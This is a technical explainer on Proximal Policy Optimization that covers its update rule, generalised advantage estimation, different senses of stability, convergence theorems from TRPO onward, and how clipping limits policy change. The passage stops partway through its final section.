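# Proximal Policy Optimization in deployed systems: what its stability guarantees cover and how it performs outside benchmarks

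## How PPO works and what "stable" can mean

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers at OpenAI published it in 2017. PPO trains a decision-making rule, usually a neural network, through a long series of small changes. Engineers have used it and its variants to train language models and controllers for robots, vehicles and a satellite. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, attribute its wide adoption to its simplicity, stability and empirical performance. But "stability" has several meanings. PPO's designers did not set out to ensure that a trained controller would keep a machine steady, though an operator who hears that the algorithm is stable may conclude that it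 will.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

At each time step, the system being controlled is in some *state*, which for a four-legged robot might be its joint angles, body tilt and speed. The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and an action might be a set of joint torques. The program draws an action from those probabilities, the robot moves into a new state, and a formula written by the designers computes a *reward*, a number that might be higher for forward progress and lower for a fall. In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many implementations instead treat the entire answer as one action.

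Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. From time t onward the return is

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. For language models the usual choice is γ = 1, because what matters is the whole answer and not the single token.

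The algorithm uses two further quantities to determine which actions to encourage. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under the current policy. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state, so it measures how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. Neither quantity is known exactly in problems of realistic size, so a second network, the *critic*, learns to predict future reward from experience, and the algorithm estimates advantages from its predictions.

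PPO is a policy gradient method. These methods adjust the network's weights, written θ, to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable, each in proportion to the size of the advantage. The update is valid only for actions that the current policy produced, and after one step the data come from an older policy. The simplest methods therefore take one step per batch and then collect a new batch, which requires a lot of data. Taking many steps on each batch would require less, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) reported in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that this often produces "destructively large policy updates".

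An earlier algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), dealt with the problem by capping the KL divergence between the old and new policies. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. But TRPO was complex because each update required approximately solving a constrained optimisation problem, and it did not work with some common network designs, such as those in which the policy and the critic share weights. Schulman and colleagues wanted PPO to match TRPO's data efficiency and reliability using ordinary gradient steps and a few changed lines of code.

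### One iteration of PPO

Each iteration begins with a *rollout*, a batch of experience collected by running the current policy. Several copies of the environment can run in parallel. For every step, the program stores the state, the action, the reward and the probability the policy gave that action at the time.

Next come the advantage estimates. PPO normally computes them by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a method from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Its building block is the gap between what the critic predicted and what one more step of experience suggests:

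δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 10 from the present state. The robot earns a reward of 1 and arrives in a state for which the critic predicts 12. With γ = 0.99 the gap is 1 + 11.88 − 10 = 2.88, so the step went better than expected. GAE adds up such gaps over the rest of the rollout and gives less weight to the later ones. With n steps left,

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … + (γλ)ⁿ⁻¹δₜ₊ₙ₋₁

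The hat on Â marks an estimate. The 2017 paper misprints the last exponent. The parameter λ (lambda), again between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0 only the first gap remains, and any error in the critic's predictions passes directly into the estimate. At λ = 1 the critic's intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving mostly the rollout's rewards, which vary a good deal by chance. Values around 0.95 are a compromise between critic error and this chance variation.

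If a rollout ends because the episode is over, for example because the robot fell, there is no future reward and the program must replace V(sₜ₊₁) with zero. If data collection merely stopped there, the program must keep the critic's prediction. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, lists this among the things to check when training goes wrong. Döring and colleagues found a subtler flaw in how GAE handles the end of a rollout. GAE is in effect a weighted average of estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. Near the end of a rollout the longer estimates do not exist, and the truncated formula puts all of their weight on the longest one available. With λ = 0.95 and ten steps left, that estimate carries 63 per cent of the weight. Correcting the weights brought a significant improvement on Lunar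 Lander, a simulated landing task in which much depends on the final reward.

With the advantages fixed, the program starts to change the policy. For each stored action it computes the *probability ratio*

ρₜ(θ) = π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ÷ π(aₜ | sₜ; θ₀)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability of action aₜ in state sₜ under the weights θ now in training, and θ₀ stands for the weights that collected the data. The ratio equals 1 at the start. A ratio of 1.5 means that the action has become half again as probable as it was. PPO then maximises the clipped objective:

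L(θ) = average over t of min( ρₜ(θ)Âₜ , clip(ρₜ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ )

The function "clip" leaves the ratio unchanged while it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. The number ε (epsilon) is a setting, commonly 0.2. With that setting, if an action has an estimated advantage of 2, raising its ratio from 1 to 1.2 raises its term in the objective from 2 to 2.4. The term then stays at 2.4, so making the action more probable does not improve it further. For an action with a negative advantage, the term stops improving once the ratio has fallen to 0.8. Because the objective uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped expressions, clipping only limits improvements. If the ratio of an action with advantage −2 has risen to 1.5, the term is −3 rather than the clipped −2.4, so a change in the wrong direction is still penalised in full.

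The critic trains on the same batch by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and targets computed from the rollout. When the policy and critic networks share weights, Schulman and colleagues use a single objective made up of the clipped term, minus a coefficient times the critic's squared error, plus a small bonus for randomness in the policy's choices so that it keeps exploring.

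The program shuffles the batch, cuts it into minibatches and takes a gradient step on each, usually passing over the batch several times. At the first step the ratio is 1 everywhere, so the step is an ordinary policy gradient step. Döring and colleagues describe later steps as increasingly biased, because the policy moves away from the one that produced the data. After the last pass, the program discards the batch, runs the updated policy to collect a new one and starts again.

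The amount of training PPO does between two rollouts varies widely. The table compares the settings Schulman and colleagues used for simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 with the defaults in Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching software, as listed in OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* documentation.

| Setting | Simulated robots | Atari games | Spinning Up default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per rollout | 2,048 | 1,024 (8 copies × 128) | 4,000 |
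| Passes over the batch | 10, in minibatches of 64 | 3, in minibatches of 256 | not set as passes |
| Policy gradient steps per rollout | 320 (one copy) | 12 | at most 80 |
| Discount γ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GAE parameter λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.1, shrinking to 0 | 0.2 |

For language models, Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. "One PPO update" can therefore mean a single step or several hundred, and the same ε can allow different amounts of policy change. Many implementations add another limit. Spinning Up, for example, stops taking policy steps on a batch once the average KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold because, according to its documentation, clipping alone can still leave the new policy too far from the old one.

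Policy updates clearly need some restraint. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average was −0.39 without any clipping or penalty and 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2. The unrestrained average was negative because of a single task, the running robot HalfCheetah, so the exact gap means little, but its direction is hard to dispute. The evidence for clipping over other kinds of restraint is weaker. A penalty on KL divergence, adjusted automatically during training, averaged 0.74, and 21 runs per setting are not many for distinguishing 0.74 from 0.82.

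### Three meanings of "stable"

*Update stability* means that the policy changes only a little from one update to the next. The clipped objective directly encourages this, but only by removing the incentive for a large change. Lee's notes call clipping "not a hard trust region or a safety guarantee".

*Training stability* means that performance does not collapse over a whole training run. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026), a study of controllers that assemble the input for language models, defines it similarly, as expected reward not falling, apart from noise, as episodes accumulate. Schulman and colleagues had something similar in mind when they credited PPO with the "stability and reliability of trust-region methods". Small updates help because one very bad update can ruin the policy that collects the next batch, but they are not enough. A run of one million steps with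 rollouts of 2,048 contains about 488 updates, and limiting each one does not determine their combined effect. If the critic's errors are systematic, the policy can get steadily worse in small steps.

*Closed-loop stability* means that a physical or digital system stays within safe limits while the trained policy runs it. The loop is the circuit from state to action to next state. Control engineers use a stricter definition. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) calls a policy stable around a target state if trajectories that begin near the target remain near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity comparable to energy that is lowest at the target. If the policy makes this quantity fall at every step from every state in some region around the target, a system that starts near the target stays near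 it and converges to it.

PPO's objective does not include a Lyapunov condition, which would have to hold at every state in the region. The objective is an average over the states in a rollout. A policy that balances a pole from 99 starting positions and drops it from the hundredth can still have an excellent average return. The probability ratio also compares two policies in the same state, not one policy's behaviour in two neighbouring states. Even if every training update was tiny, the resulting controller may react very differently to nearly identical sensor readings, which can shake a machine badly.

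*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the closed-loop guarantees that come with each family of learning methods. It lists robust stability and constraint satisfaction among the guarantees for several methods that first fit a model of the system and then design a controller that accounts for the model's errors. PPO belongs to the model-free reinforcement learning family because it learns without a model of the system's dynamics, and the table's entry for that family is "none intrinsic".

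That wording leaves room for guarantees from other sources, and several groups have tried to supply the closed-loop stability that PPO's clipping does not. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of PPO that lowers an action's advantage when a learned Lyapunov function is rising. In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) look for a stability certificate for a policy that has already been trained. They succeeded on standard simulated tasks after relaxing the classical condition so that the Lyapunov function only has to fall on average over several steps. *React to Surprises* (2025) restricts the network so that every possible setting of its weights gives a stable loop, whatever the training algorithm, reward or data.

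Rewards often encourage steady behaviour. A robot that loses reward for falling will usually learn not to fall in the situations it practises, but PPO would train it just as smoothly to fall if falling were rewarded. The robot's steadiness comes from the reward and the practice, and extends only as far as they do.

### Frozen policies and continued training

How much this matters in use depends on whether training continues after deployment. Schoellig and colleagues distinguish offline learning, in which data collection and learning come before operation, from online learning, in which the policy changes during operation.

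For machines, PPO suits the offline arrangement because it needs fresh experience for every update. Lee recommends it where that experience is easy to generate, as in simulators that run many copies of a robot in parallel. Collecting that much data on a real robot means wear, delay and many falls, and Lee points to algorithms that reuse old experience when new experience is hard to collect. Developers therefore typically train the policy in simulation, *freeze* it so that its weights no longer change, and copy it to the machine.

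Once the policy is frozen, PPO's update rule no longer operates, so update stability describes only how the policy was trained. The robot's onboard computer reads the sensors, passes the readings through the network and sends the resulting action to the motors. It doesn't compute advantages or a probability ratio, and it doesn't use the critic. Clipping limits the incentive to move the weights far from one version to the next, so it has no effect once they stop changing. A network with the same weights would behave the same way if another algorithm had trained it. If the robot meets ice that was never in the simulator, the policy's response depends on those weights and the robot's physics, and PPO has no mechanism to moderate it.

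Continued training is more common in software, where a failed action does less harm. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its models on how programmers respond to them. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for making no suggestion, so the expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the training cycle for Composer, the company's coding agent, takes about five hours.

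Neither account names PPO, so they illustrate the arrangement but are not evidence about the algorithm. The speed is needed because policy gradient steps require data from the current policy, which is also why PPO discards its batches. Here, the only way to get such data is to deploy the current policy to users.

In such a system, the size of an update matters to users because the product's behaviour may change between morning and afternoon. A rule like clipping therefore remains relevant after deployment, which it does not on a robot with frozen weights. But each released version stays fixed for hours, and during that time the update rule does not protect users from bad suggestions. Before each Composer release, Cursor tests the new version for significant regressions rather than relying on small updates to keep bad versions from users, because an updated model can turn out worse than its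 predecessor in unexpected ways.

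## What has been proved, and under which assumptions

The theory behind PPO was developed to guarantee that every update leaves a policy at least as good as before, which would make regression testing unnecessary. The resulting guarantee holds only for updates much smaller than the ones used in practice. Later theorems about PPO's own update rule prove a weaker result, that training approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer help.

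### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the difference in expected return between two policies. Write J(π) for the expected return of the old policy π, and A(s, a) for the advantage of an action measured against π. Then for any new policy π′, and leaving out a scale factor,

J(π′) − J(π) = E′[ A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + … ]

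where E′ is the average over episodes in which π′ chooses the actions.

The proof uses the fact that the advantage of the action at time t equals, on average, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where V is the value under the old policy. Multiplying each of these terms by γᵗ and summing them along an episode leaves the discounted rewards minus V(s₀), because the value of every intermediate state appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The discounted rewards average to J(π′), because π′ chose the actions, and V(s₀) averages to J(π).

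It follows that the return cannot fall if the new policy's actions have an average advantage of zero or more in every state. With estimated advantages and a neural network, that average will almost always be negative in some states, so the change in return depends on the balance of gains and losses across states. The lemma weights each state by how often the new policy visits it, but the rollout records the states that the old policy visited.

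The usual remedy is to use the old policy's visits instead. This gives a *surrogate*, an approximation to J(π′) that a program can compute from existing data. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, it is PPO's objective without the clipping. Suppose a robot rarely takes a shortcut across a narrow beam, and an update makes it do so often. The surrogate includes the benefit of choosing the shortcut but still weights the beam by the old policy's rare visits, so clumsiness on the beam counts for little. The error is negligible for a very small update because the surrogate and the true return have the same slope at the old policy, but this doesn't establish how small the update must be.

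### The bound behind TRPO

Kakade and Langford answered the question for one kind of update, in which the new policy follows the old one with probability 1 − α and a different policy with probability α. Neural network policies do not normally have this form. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any pair of policies that choose actions at random. They replaced α with the largest *total variation distance* between the two policies in any state, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Their bound is

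J(π′) ≥ surrogate(π′) − [4γA_max ÷ (1 − γ)²] × α²

where A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The TRPO paper writes ε for this quantity, the letter that PPO uses for its clip range.

The proof compares the two policies acting side by side and agreeing as often as possible, so that at each step they disagree with probability at most α. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement. It is wrong only if the policies disagree again after an earlier disagreement has led them to different states, and two disagreements have probability of order α². The chance of an earlier disagreement by time t is at most tα, and summing tγᵗ over all future steps gives γ/(1 − γ)². The penalty therefore grows very quickly as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

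The square of the total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, so α² can be replaced by the largest KL divergence in any state. Choosing the policy that maximises the surrogate minus the penalty then cannot lower the true return. The old policy scores exactly J(π) on this objective, because its surrogate is J(π) and its penalty is zero. The maximum is therefore at least J(π), and the true return of the chosen policy is at least this maximum.

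At ordinary settings, this bound guarantees very little. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. Setting A_max = 1 favors the bound, since advantages could be close to 100 with these rewards. The penalty constant is then 4 × 0.99 × 1 ÷ 0.0001 = 39,600, and a maximum KL divergence of 0.01 across states gives a penalty of 396. The bound then guarantees only that the new return exceeds some number far below zero, which is true of every policy because no reward is negative.

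*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the sharper form of the inequality between the two distances, with a factor of ½. That would halve the penalty to 198, still about twice the highest possible return. Even then, if the surrogate predicts a gain of one point, the bound would certify the update only if the largest KL divergence stayed below about 0.00005. The penalty is smaller relative to the maximum return over short horizons. At γ = 0.9, the original penalty for a divergence of 0.01 is 3.6 against a maximum return of 10, so the bound at least rules out a total collapse from a good starting policy.

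### What TRPO gives up in practice

The penalty in Schulman and colleagues' theorem would make the steps very small, so their TRPO algorithm instead maximises the surrogate subject to a fixed limit on the KL divergence, which they set at 0.01 in all of their experiments. This permits larger steps, but the proof that the return cannot fall no longer applies.

They also limited the average divergence over the states in the rollout instead of the largest divergence in any state, because a separate constraint for every state would be impractical. A rollout of 4,000 states can have an average divergence of 0.01 even if one state has a divergence of 40 and the others have none. In that one state, the two policies would behave almost entirely differently. Finally, the theorem assumes that the advantages are known exactly, whereas the algorithm estimates them from samples and solves the constrained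 problem only approximately.

The experiments suggest that these compromises often do little harm. The limit could be enforced in every state on only one task, balancing a pole on a cart, and learning there was somewhat slower than with the average limit but otherwise similar. On simulated hopping and walking, TRPO learned to move forward while a version with a fixed penalty did not. These results are averages over five runs on a few simulated tasks, so they support TRPO as a practical method but do not restore the guarantee.

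Later work recovered part of the improvement guarantee. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) contains an improvement bound based on the average divergence, which is the quantity TRPO limits. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses a bound of the same kind to show that the size of the trust region limits how much a TRPO-style update can reduce the return. This result is weaker than a guarantee of improvement, but it applies to the kind of update TRPO makes.

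PPO does not constrain the divergence between the old and new policies. TRPO's bound would still apply to a PPO update if something else kept this divergence tiny in every state. Whether clipping enforces even a weaker limit is a separate question. The theorems about PPO either assume such a limit or do not rely on TRPO's argument.

### PPO as gradient ascent with a growing bias

Convergence theorems for PPO mostly bound the squared length of the *gradient*, the list of rates at which the expected return changes as each weight changes. This squared length should become small as training goes on. When the gradient is zero, the weights are at a *stationary point*, where, to a first approximation, no small change to them improves the policy.

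Döring and colleagues compare each PPO step with a step along the true gradient, without relying on the connection with TRPO. In principle, old data can give the true gradient for a changed policy, but this requires multiplying all the probability ratios from the start of the episode. A hundred ratios of 1.05 multiply to about 131, so a few episodes would dominate the estimate. For each action, PPO keeps only that action's ratio, clips it and uses advantages measured against the old policy. Each of these shortcuts introduces bias.

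Their first theorem limits that bias:

| true gradient at θ − PPO's direction at θ | ≤ M × | θ − θ₀ |

Here θ₀ is again the weights used to collect the data, and M is a constant that depends on the problem. The two directions are the same at the start of a batch, and the possible error then grows in proportion to how far the weights have moved from θ₀.

Döring and colleagues first work out the consequences for an idealised PPO that knows its average update direction exactly. Let C be the number of rollouts, K the number of gradient steps on each, η the learning rate and Δ the gap between the initial return and the best achievable one. If the learning rate is small enough, the smallest squared gradient found during training is at most

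2Δ ÷ (ηCK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)M²G² ÷ 6

where G is an upper limit on the length of the update direction. The first part measures how far training still has to go, and it shrinks with every step, including steps on old data. The second part is the cost of using old data. Going from 10 steps per rollout to 20 halves the first part and multiplies the second by about 4.3.

When K is large, this bound depends on the learning rate and the number of steps almost entirely through their product. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps gives nearly the same result, without collecting more experience. This offers an explanation of why PPO works well that does not rely on TRPO's guarantee. Engineers rarely know the ideal learning rate, so they choose a cautious one, and the extra steps make up for it. If the learning rate is ideal, extra steps can be useless or harmful. On a quadratic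 function, for instance, one ideal step reaches the maximum, and any biased step after it moves away.

The main theorem covers minibatches drawn from a reshuffled rollout, as in real PPO. In a simplified form, its bound on the smallest expected squared gradient at the start of any pass over the data is

2Δ ÷ (ηCK) + c₁(ηK)² + c₂ηK ÷ ε + 12σ² ÷ N + 12T²P²b²

ε is the clip range, N the number of stored steps, σ² the sampling noise, T the episode length, P a limit on how fast the logarithm of an action's probability can change with the weights, and b the critic's systematic error in the advantage estimates. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the problem. More rollouts reduce the first term, and smaller total movement per rollout reduces the second and third. Neither change affects the last two terms. If the critic is consistently wrong by a fixed amount, the bound does not guarantee convergence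 to a stationary point, however long training lasts.

The proof requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, policies whose probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, and advantage estimates with bounded error. Döring and colleagues call this last assumption, about the critic, undesirable but unavoidable given current deep learning theory. They also simplify the clipping by ignoring any sample whose ratio has left the range, whereas real PPO still corrects a ratio that has moved in the harmful direction. They describe the theorem's constants as "huge" and recommend using it for structural understanding rather than for choosing settings.

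Their work on finite episodes also exposed the flaw described earlier in how GAE handles the end of a rollout. Their correction shares the weight among all available estimates in the intended proportions, which lowers the longest estimate's share in the earlier example from 63 per cent to about 8 per cent. In 20 runs on Lunar Lander, the correction outperformed the standard formula only when it used the step at which each episode actually ended. A version that always counted to the fixed limit of 1,000 steps did about as well as the standard formula. The correction makes the estimates rely more on the critic, so it may not help where the critic is poor.

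### Policy, critic and clipping together

Döring and colleagues assume that the critic's advantage estimates have limited error. In practice, the critic is learning alongside the policy. Its errors distort the policy's updates, and each change in the policy alters the returns that the critic has to predict. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed this feedback in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. "Closed-loop" in the title refers to the feedback between policy and critic during training, not to closed-loop stability.

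Their theorem bounds two averages over the training run, the squared gradient of the expected return and the squared distance between the critic's weights and the best weights for the current policy. In outline, the bound on the gradient is

( optimisation error + noise + critic error + 4F ) ÷ ( 1 − c )

The optimisation error shrinks as training continues. The number c measures the strength of the feedback. The proof applies only if c is below 1, though training may still succeed when it is higher. The value of c grows with the square of the policy's learning rate divided by the critic's, so it is smaller when the critic learns quickly compared with the policy. If c is 0.5, the feedback doubles all the other errors in the bound. At λ = 1, c is zero because the advantage estimates no longer depend on the critic's intermediate predictions.

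F is the error floor, which longer training cannot lower unless the settings change. Its three parts are all proportional to S, the square of the largest advantage estimate times the square of the largest possible gradient of an action's log-probability. If the true advantages stay within the same limit as the estimates, the squared policy gradient cannot exceed S for any policy, even an untrained one, so a bound above S is uninformative.

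The table gives the floor for 100-step episodes with two actions, a clip range of 0.2, a KL divergence of at most 0.01 from the policy that collected the data, and a probability of at least 0.1 for every action.

| Source of error | Contribution to 4F, as a multiple of S | In the example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing a finite batch | 64b ÷ p² | up to 6,400 | more episodes per rollout |
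| Policy drift | 32κ(1 + √H)² | 39 | smaller KL budget |
| Clipping | 32κ(1 + 1/ε)² | 12 | smaller KL budget, wider clip range |

Here p is the smallest action probability, κ (kappa) the KL budget and H the episode length. The factor b is the number of different episodes that could occur divided by four times the number in the rollout, capped at 1. Two actions over 100 steps allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ different episodes, so in such a problem b is 1 for any realistic rollout. Su and colleagues also prove a version for finite problems with a tabular critic, which stores a separate value for each state. The number of possible episodes does not appear in that version, but drift and clipping alone make the bound about 50 times S. As with TRPO's bound, an ordinary KL divergence of 0.01 is far too large for the guarantee to be numerically meaningful. Su and colleagues call their constants conservative.

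How the terms vary is more informative than their size. A narrower clip range makes the clipping term larger, even though it looks more cautious, and the simplified bound of Döring and colleagues behaves in the same way. When the policy moves a given distance, more samples fall outside a narrower range. Clipping removes their contributions, so the remaining samples give a more distorted estimate of the true gradient. This applies only if the KL divergence stays the same. In practice, a narrower range may also make the policy move less, and Su and colleagues do not claim that the real bias always grows.

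The assumptions are demanding:

- **KL budget.** The average divergence from the policy that collected the data must stay within κ at every step. Su and colleagues assume this and do not derive it from clipping. An ordinary check on a sample, of the kind many implementations use to stop early, does not establish it without further calibration.
- **Minimum action probability.** No relevant action may become less probable than p. Training works against this, since it steadily reduces the probability of bad actions, and the batch term grows as 1/p².
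- **Learnable critic.** Some setting of the critic's weights must predict the returns exactly. Near that setting its training error must have no misleading flat regions, and the best setting must move smoothly as the policy changes.
- **Fixed reward.** The rule that assigns rewards may not change during training.

The analysed algorithm also recomputes the advantages before every gradient step, whereas PPO normally computes them once per rollout, and it omits the advantage rescaling that many implementations apply. Su and colleagues state that the guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural-network PPO. Their experiments, on a two-step problem and an eight-step chain, illustrate the mechanisms but do not test the predicted rate.

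That rate requires the learning rates and the KL budget to shrink, and the batches to grow, on a particular schedule that depends on the length of the run. The bound on both errors then falls in proportion to T to the power −2/5, where T is the number of updates. Halving the bound takes about 5.7 times as many updates and, because the batches also grow, about 11 times as many fresh episodes. Runs commonly use a constant clip range, batch size and KL threshold, which does not follow such a schedule, so their error bound stops shrinking before it reaches zero.

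### Other convergence results

Some earlier theorems reach a stronger conclusion, that training finds the best policy, but they change the algorithm or make stronger assumptions. In 2019 Liu, Cai, Yang and Wang proved such a result for very wide neural networks and the version of PPO that uses a KL penalty. According to *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Jin, Li and Wang, 2024), the variant in that proof no longer involves the ratio between the new and old policies.

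*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) extends global convergence proofs to versions of PPO with clipping. In the simplest case, the policy is a table with a separate entry for every action in every state, the advantages are exact, and training visits every combination of state and action infinitely often. The policy's value then converges to the best possible in every state. For neural networks, the algorithm first finds an improved target policy directly, then trains a wide two-layer network to imitate it. The error of the best policy so far shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations, and the clip range affects only the constant factor. The theorem shows that clipping is compatible with finding the best policy, but it does not show that standard PPO implementations find it, because they do not split the update into these two steps.

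Jin and colleagues analyzed an algorithm closer to the original PPO but proved a weaker result. They did not assume that the gradient of the log-probabilities is bounded, and they point out that for neural networks it may not be. With bounded rewards, smoothly varying action probabilities and suitably decreasing learning rates, their version of PPO approaches a stationary point, up to an error from biased sampling and biased advantage estimates. If both biases are zero, the gradient converges to zero. They do not establish whether the policies at these stationary points perform well.

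A version of PPO for *model predictive control* has a guarantee that does not require a penalty like TRPO's. In model predictive control, the controller simulates many candidate sequences of control inputs, improves its plan, carries out the first input and then plans again. In *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026) used PPO's clipped objective to improve the distribution that generates the candidates, so that one batch of simulations can be used for several updates. They measured progress by a cost that gives the most weight to the lowest-cost sequences, and proved that an update that does not lower the clipped objective cannot raise this cost.

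The penalty disappears because each planning problem starts from one fixed state and treats the whole sequence of inputs as a single choice. The simulation of each sequence already includes everything that follows from it, so a new plan cannot lead to states in which the old data carry the wrong weights. Wang and colleagues also proved convergence to a stationary point when the candidates follow a bell-shaped distribution of fixed width. Both results assume exact averages, which would require simulating infinitely many sequences. They concern the quality of one plan in the simulator and do not establish that a robot remains stable as it replans repeatedly.

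### What a stationary point is worth

The gradient is zero at the best policy, but also on a plateau. Kakade and Langford gave an example with a corridor of 50 states, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal from the far end. Until it does, every gradient estimated from its experience is zero, and the true gradient is also extremely small. This untrained policy therefore almost meets the convergence theorems' criterion, which is a gradient of zero.

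Exact gradients do not remove the problem. Kakade and Langford's other example has two states, and the policy at first spends 80 per cent of its time in one and 20 per cent in the other. As training improves its behaviour in the more common state, the policy visits the other less, until it spends only about one ten-millionth of its time there. Improvement then almost stops for a very long time, because the policy visits that state so rarely that behaving better there adds almost nothing to its return. This happened with infinitely small steps, so limiting the size of updates would not have prevented it.

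They also derived a bound on how far such a policy may be from the best one. If no policy could achieve more than some small average advantage over the states that the current policy visits, the gap to the best policy can be as large as that small number multiplied by a mismatch factor. This factor is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the current one does. If the best policy spends half its time in a state that the current policy visits once in a million steps, the factor is 500,000. Wider exploration reduces it, and Huang and colleagues require an extreme form of such exploration, in which training visits everything infinitely often. The main theorems of Döring and of Su include no comparable guarantee of exploration and do not bound the distance to the best policy.

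Döring and colleagues bound the smallest gradient at any point they measure during training, and Su and colleagues bound the average over all updates. Neither bound applies specifically to the last policy, which is often the one developers keep, so a run could satisfy either bound and still deteriorate shortly before the end.

The theorems give no assurance outside the training environment, because the expected return J is defined by particular starting conditions, dynamics and reward. Loading a five-kilogram package onto a robot changes the dynamics and therefore J. Weights that give a zero gradient for the unloaded robot will generally not do so for the loaded one, and even the best possible policy for the unloaded robot may drop the package. The proofs require the reward to be bounded and fixed, but not to reflect what the designers wanted, so a policy that has perfectly optimised a badly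 chosen reward still satisfies every theorem.

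## Whether clipping keeps successive policies close

TRPO's bound and Su and colleagues' theorem both assume that the policy stays close to the one that collected the data. Clipping is meant to ensure this in PPO, but it applies only to the actions in the rollout and can only remove an action's contribution to the gradient.

### When the gradient vanishes

For one stored action, the gradient of the unclipped term is

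ρₜÂₜ × (gradient of log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ))

Clipping either leaves this gradient unchanged or sets it to zero, depending on the ratio and the sign of the advantage.

| Ratio ρₜ | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − ε | Full gradient, raises the ratio | Zero |
| Between 1 − ε and 1 + ε | Full gradient, raises the ratio | Full gradient, lowers the ratio |
| Above 1 + ε | Zero | Full gradient, lowers the ratio |

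An action's gradient vanishes only when its probability ratio has already moved past the limit in the desired direction, because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested a version that clips without taking the minimum, so that the gradient vanishes everywhere outside the range. This version failed on all of the paper's simulated robot tasks, apparently because actions whose ratios had moved the wrong way could get stuck outside the range.

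Clipping can at most set an action's gradient to zero. With a clip range of 0.2, an action with a positive advantage contributes no gradient at a probability ratio of 1.21 or 3, so its own term in the objective never pulls the ratio back towards 1.

Colletti and Holzinger (2026) proved in *KLip-PPO* that the clipped gradient equals the gradient of an objective with a KL term whose coefficient varies from sample to sample. The coefficient is zero wherever the table shows a full gradient. Elsewhere it is just large enough for the term to cancel the action's contribution to the gradient. The term does not always act like an ordinary KL penalty, which, when estimated from the rollout, raises the probability of every sampled action. If an action has a positive advantage and a ratio above the limit, the coefficient in *KLip-PPO* has the opposite sign, so the term lowers that action's probability.

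### How a ratio passes the limit

At the first gradient step on a new batch, every ratio equals 1 and clipping is inactive. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that clipping therefore does not limit the size of an individual step. If one large step raises an action's ratio from 1 to 3, clipping only keeps that action from pushing the ratio higher in later steps.

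Once a sample's probability ratio passes the clipping limit, that sample stops pushing the ratio further, but other samples can still do so because they all update the same network weights. Suppose the limit is 1.2 and a rollout contains 50 nearly identical states in which leaning left had a positive advantage. The ratio has reached 1.25 in one state and 1.1 in the other 49. Those 49 samples still push to make leaning left more probable, and the network can hardly raise the probability in their states without also raising it in the fiftieth.

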